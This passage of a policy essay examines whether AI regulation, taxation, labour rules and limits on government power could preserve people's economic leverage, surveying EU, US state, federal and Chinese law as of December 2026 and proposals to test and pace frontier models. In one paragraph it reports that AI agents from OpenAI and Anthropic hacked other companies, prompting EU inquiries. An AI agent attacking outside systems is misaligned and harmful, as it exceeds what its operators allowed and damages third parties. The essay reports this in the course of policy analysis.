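Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose their reason to do so. Governments should also pass these protections before then. It is easier to guarantee people a share of money before anyone has started spending it. Alaska could have protected its dividend when oil revenue was more than the state needed. Now the fund's earnings pay for more than half of the state's operations, so legislators who wanted to guarantee the full dividend would have to raise taxes or cut services.

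## Could regulation keep developers and governments answerable to people?

Legal protection for a basic income would matter only once people depended on one. Governments could step in earlier by controlling how companies develop AI, how employers use it and who owns it. But most of the current debate is about making AI safe, and safe AI could still take away people's economic leverage.

### What each kind of rule can prevent

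| Kind of rule | What it could prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety testing and incident reporting** | AI escapes control or helps someone cause a catastrophe | Safe AI replaces workers |
| **Consumer protection** | Companies deceive users or make them dependent | AI harms people who don't use it |
| **Competition and ownership rules** | A few owners control the most capable AI | Many owners all replace their staff |
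| **Labour rules** | Employers dismiss people suddenly or let AI manage them unfairly | New companies never hire anyone |
| **Taxation** | People without work become destitute | They depend on whoever pays them |

Good safety rules could speed up the loss of leverage predicted in the argument about obedient AI. Suppose a government tests every powerful model and the tests work perfectly. A bank buys an approved model and uses it to replace 10,000 employees. The model never lies, leaks data or escapes control, so nobody has broken a safety rule. Approval may even have made the decision easier, because the bank's directors no longer fear that the model will ruin them.

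Labour rules address that loss more directly, but most regulate how employers treat workers rather than whether they employ any. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which summarises the EU's main AI law, lists software that sorts job applications as "high-risk". Makers and users of such software will have to control its risks, but an employer can still buy it to replace a recruiter.

Some workers have won stronger protection by striking. Hollywood writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract that prevents studios from treating AI as a writer. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, and their contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports until 2030. Employers agreed because they needed these workers. When the contracts expire, the unions will have to win the same terms again, possibly with less bargaining power.

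### The law in December 2026

| Place | Main AI rules | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks; chatbots must identify themselves as AI | Formal requests for information since August |
| **California** | The largest developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of a violation, which OpenAI denies |
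| **New York** | Similar rules start on January 1, 2027 | Not yet possible |
| **US federal government** | A voluntary agreement with six companies | None under the agreement |
| **China** | Companies must register public chatbots and label AI-made content | Regulators have acted against thousands of AI products |

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order changes or take the model off the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is about 11 days' sales, or $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter sales rate. The power to withdraw a model is the stronger threat, because losing the European market would cost a company far more.

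The AI Office prefers to start by talking. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, it asked both developers how many incidents there had been and what they had changed. Formal investigations could begin in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), although lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

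The office also has few people to check what developers tell it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter warning that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations.

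The EU AI Act rules that most directly affect people's working lives aren't in force yet. EU lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The United States has no federal law that requires safety tests for advanced AI. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

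States have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose their safety practices, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are mostly relying on older consumer-protection laws, which can apply to chatbots even if legislators didn't foresee them.

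China supervises AI services more closely than the United States does, but its rules make companies answerable to the state. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots, put them through security assessments and make sure their output reflects "core socialist values". In the first phase of a crackdown in 2025, the internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products. Chinese citizens can't vote the government out, so they have little power to make it use this control for their benefit.

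An undemocratic government may still protect jobs if it fears unrest, much as Oman's sultan expanded public services. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had acted unlawfully when it switched to AI and dismissed a man who collected map data.

### Testing models and slowing down

Amodei compares AI with aircraft in the safety section of his June 2026 essay. Under his proposal, developers would have to let outsiders test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A public agency or government-approved private testers could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

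Aviation regulators have helped make flying extremely safe, but they have also trusted manufacturers too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI testers who depended on developers for information or income could make similar mistakes, and they would understand AI systems much less well than aircraft engineers understand planes.

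A test before release also comes too late for a model that causes harm inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a law covering risk assessment, testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that developers would have to assess a model when they began training it or using it internally. An agency could stop a training run if a model was becoming too capable for its safeguards. Parekh compares this to a licence to train.

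The plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 180 days, with each model doing much of the work on its successor. A 90-day wait would reduce its output over three years from about six generations to four. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

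The slower pace under Amodei's plan could protect jobs, though that isn't the plan's purpose. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation can keep wages from collapsing, and it would also give workers and governments more time to adapt. But the delay wouldn't give people a say in how companies used the models afterward.

OpenAI's leaders made a rival proposal the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and to raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that they don't name anyone to enforce this.

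AI company employees had already asked for help with slowing development in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 within a week. The signatories, who included Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without the groundwork for a slowdown, companies and governments might be unable to coordinate when they need to, or might have to use much worse methods.

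The broadest proposal comes from the United Nations. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A framework could help governments recognise each other's tests and share incident reports. But the UN can't force a powerful country to join or obey, so the framework would depend on its members' cooperation.

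### Limits on governments

A government strong enough to control AI companies could also use AI against its own people. Amodei's June essay proposes several rules to prevent this. He would ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States, because a human soldier or police officer may refuse an illegal order. Any such weapons used abroad would have to respond to courts and legislators as well as commanders, possibly through an "off switch" held by a legal panel.

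He would also stop the government from buying people's personal data in bulk from private companies and using AI to analyse it. Anyone facing government action, such as a tax investigation, would have the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

These rules address the fear that a government could safely ignore people it no longer needed, though they would not preserve jobs. Limits on surveillance make it easier to organise a protest or an opposition party. If people do lose their economic leverage, these rules may protect them better than a wage subsidy would.

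### Who gains from regulation?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. He argues in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but businesses that make many small custom models can't.

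The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover every developer. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company that took in $40 million. California reduces this problem by applying SB 53's main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same cost would be at most 4%. Amodei's June plan would also exempt most small models, through a compute threshold.

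Thresholds can also miss small downloadable models, whose safeguards people can remove. A threshold low enough to cover these models raises Sacks's objection again. Even a high threshold could favour Anthropic over companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator that insisted on being able to reverse a release would therefore make open models hard to approve.

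Amodei has a commercial interest, but he may still be right about the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and argues that this is a reason not to let the companies regulate themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that doesn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could use the companies' technical knowledge while letting independent experts set the thresholds and paying evaluators from a public fund.

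*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and they have since slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, Parekh reports, and Anthropic delayed training its next model for six weeks. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the wait it wants Congress to require. But a company that waits alone for months may lose its lead, and competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. A legal requirement to wait would solve both problems.

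Slower progress has downsides even if everyone slows down together. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI eventually halved that number, a three-month delay in getting there would mean 1.25 million more deaths. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a three-month wait for new models would also delay treatments by three months. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he wants to shorten. Saving three months there would make up for the delay.

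Waiting could also bring treatments sooner if it prevented an accident that turned the public against AI or destroyed the systems that hospitals rely on. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an accident is, so critics and supporters can each choose a number that favors their preferred policy.

### Money in politics

AI companies have a lot at stake in regulation and can afford to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Both sums are less than Anthropic now takes in each day.

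New York's RAISE Act shows how a bill can become weaker before it takes effect. After industry groups opposed it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

But money didn't decide the 2026 midterms. Concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win, according to voter surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Candidates for governor who supported tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Parekh reports. As long as people can vote freely and care about an issue, they can defeat a well-funded industry. Turning these wins into law will be harder while Trump can veto bills.

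### Companies and capital that can move

Companies can most easily escape rules that depend on where they keep their offices, profits or computers. Governments have competed for these for decades. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman) found that the global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from the agreement's main provisions.

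Companies find it harder to escape rules that depend on where their customers live. When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, OpenAI added privacy information and an age check, and the service returned within about four weeks. That year, Altman suggested OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he backed down within days. The EU has about 450 million people, too many for most AI companies to give up.

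AI companies would worry much less about losing access to the EU's consumers if they earned most of their money from each other and from governments. Regulators would then have to rely on controlling things the companies still needed, such as land, electricity and chips.

### Rivalry between countries

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows by about 75% in 90 days. China could gain a considerable advantage if only American companies paused for 90 days, but neither country would fall behind the other if both paused.

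If the United States and China agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, each would need to check that the other was complying, which is difficult because work inside a data centre is easy to hide. Governments might count chips or measure electricity use, but a company could claim to be serving customers while training a model. The two countries have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which should be much easier to agree on than a shared limit because neither side has to give up an advantage.

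### When a government needs the industry's money

A government can lose interest in controlling a company that helps fund its budget. In 1998, American tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by states, agreeing to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that it had misled smokers. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states, and more than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to lower the bond.

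Ireland relies heavily on taxes from a few American companies. In 2016, the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. The Irish government fought the order in court for eight years because it wanted to remain attractive to multinationals, but lost in 2024.

A government that relied on AI taxes to pay everyone's basic income would have a much stronger reason to protect the industry. Suppose an AI model earned its developer $100 billion a year, and the government took 40% in tax. If safety regulators took the model off the market, the government would lose $40 billion and might have to cut people's payments. Voters might then oppose safety rules too. A public stake in AI companies could create the same conflict, since the public would lose money whenever a regulator restricted those companies.

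A government could reduce the conflict by saving AI revenue in a fund that invests in many industries and countries, and paying the basic income from that fund. A sudden fall in AI profits would then have little immediate effect on payments. The government could also keep the regulator's budget and staff independent of the department that collects the taxes.

### When regulation has redirected an industry

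| Industry | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs)** | Agreed in 1987 to phase them out | Almost all production ended |
| **Cars** | The US set national safety standards from 1966 | Deaths per mile in the US fell by more than three quarters |
| **Leaded petrol** | The US began to phase it out in the 1970s, about 50 years after doctors warned against it | Lead in Americans' blood fell sharply |
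| **Tobacco** | The US added warnings, taxes and advertising limits from the 1960s | Smoking fell from 42% of American adults to around 11%, over about 60 years |
| **Social media** | The US fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019 | Its share price rose and it kept its business model |

Regulation worked fastest where companies could make money by complying. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so refusing became expensive. Car companies could charge for safer cars, and their business easily survived the new safety standards. The standards helped reduce road deaths, as did better roads and medical care.

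AI safety rules could follow this pattern, since a developer can sell a safe model and may find that businesses prefer it. Protecting people's economic leverage is much harder, because one of the main reasons to buy AI is that it replaces paid work. A rule that prevented AI from replacing paid work would be closer to asking tobacco companies to sell fewer cigarettes. Governments took decades to do that, and they had a clear reason to accept a smaller tobacco industry because smokers' health would benefit.

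The risk with fines is that a company can simply pay them, as Facebook did. Its fine was about 7% of its revenue that year, more than twice the maximum percentage the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models.

### Must the rules come first?

Irwin and colleagues' case for taxing AI early also applies to other rules. Amodei describes a "window of opportunity" in which politicians are unusually willing to act, and people still have economic leverage. Rules that reduce the companies' power will probably never be easier to pass.

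Acting early also has drawbacks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that when companies set themselves rigid safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort. Europe's lawmakers faced the same dilemma with the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, and enforcement of those rules began more than five years after the proposal.

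The history of the British textile industry suggests that passing a law early isn't enough. A 1551 law banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth and replaced skilled workers. As manufacturers gained influence, Parliament suspended the old restrictions in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. When workers began smashing machines, Parliament made destroying stocking frames punishable by death. Most of the workers couldn't vote, so the law did little to protect them once powerful people wanted it repealed.

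Yet people with little power sometimes gain protection later. In 1833, Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited older children's hours. The children couldn't vote, and neither could most of their parents. Reformers campaigned for them, and some landowners who disliked the manufacturers were happy to restrain them. The law also created paid inspectors. Mill owners had largely ignored earlier laws, which had no such inspectors.

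People who lost their economic leverage could therefore still win new rules if they had sympathetic allies and the powerful disagreed among themselves, but they would have much less control over the outcome than they have now. The most urgent rules keep that disagreement possible, such as limits on surveillance, human control of the police and army, and barriers to any one group owning the most capable AI. Tax rates and testing standards are less urgent because they will need frequent revision anyway, and people can change them later if they still have the power to insist.

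Governments could avoid some of the guesswork by passing laws now that take effect only after a measurable change. For example, a tax on AI companies might rise automatically if labour's share of income stayed below a set level for two years. Companies would find it harder to block a rule that was already law, and would pay nothing extra if the predicted harm never came. But they would have reason to lobby for a change in the formula as the threshold approached, and legislators can stop following a formula, as Alaska's did.
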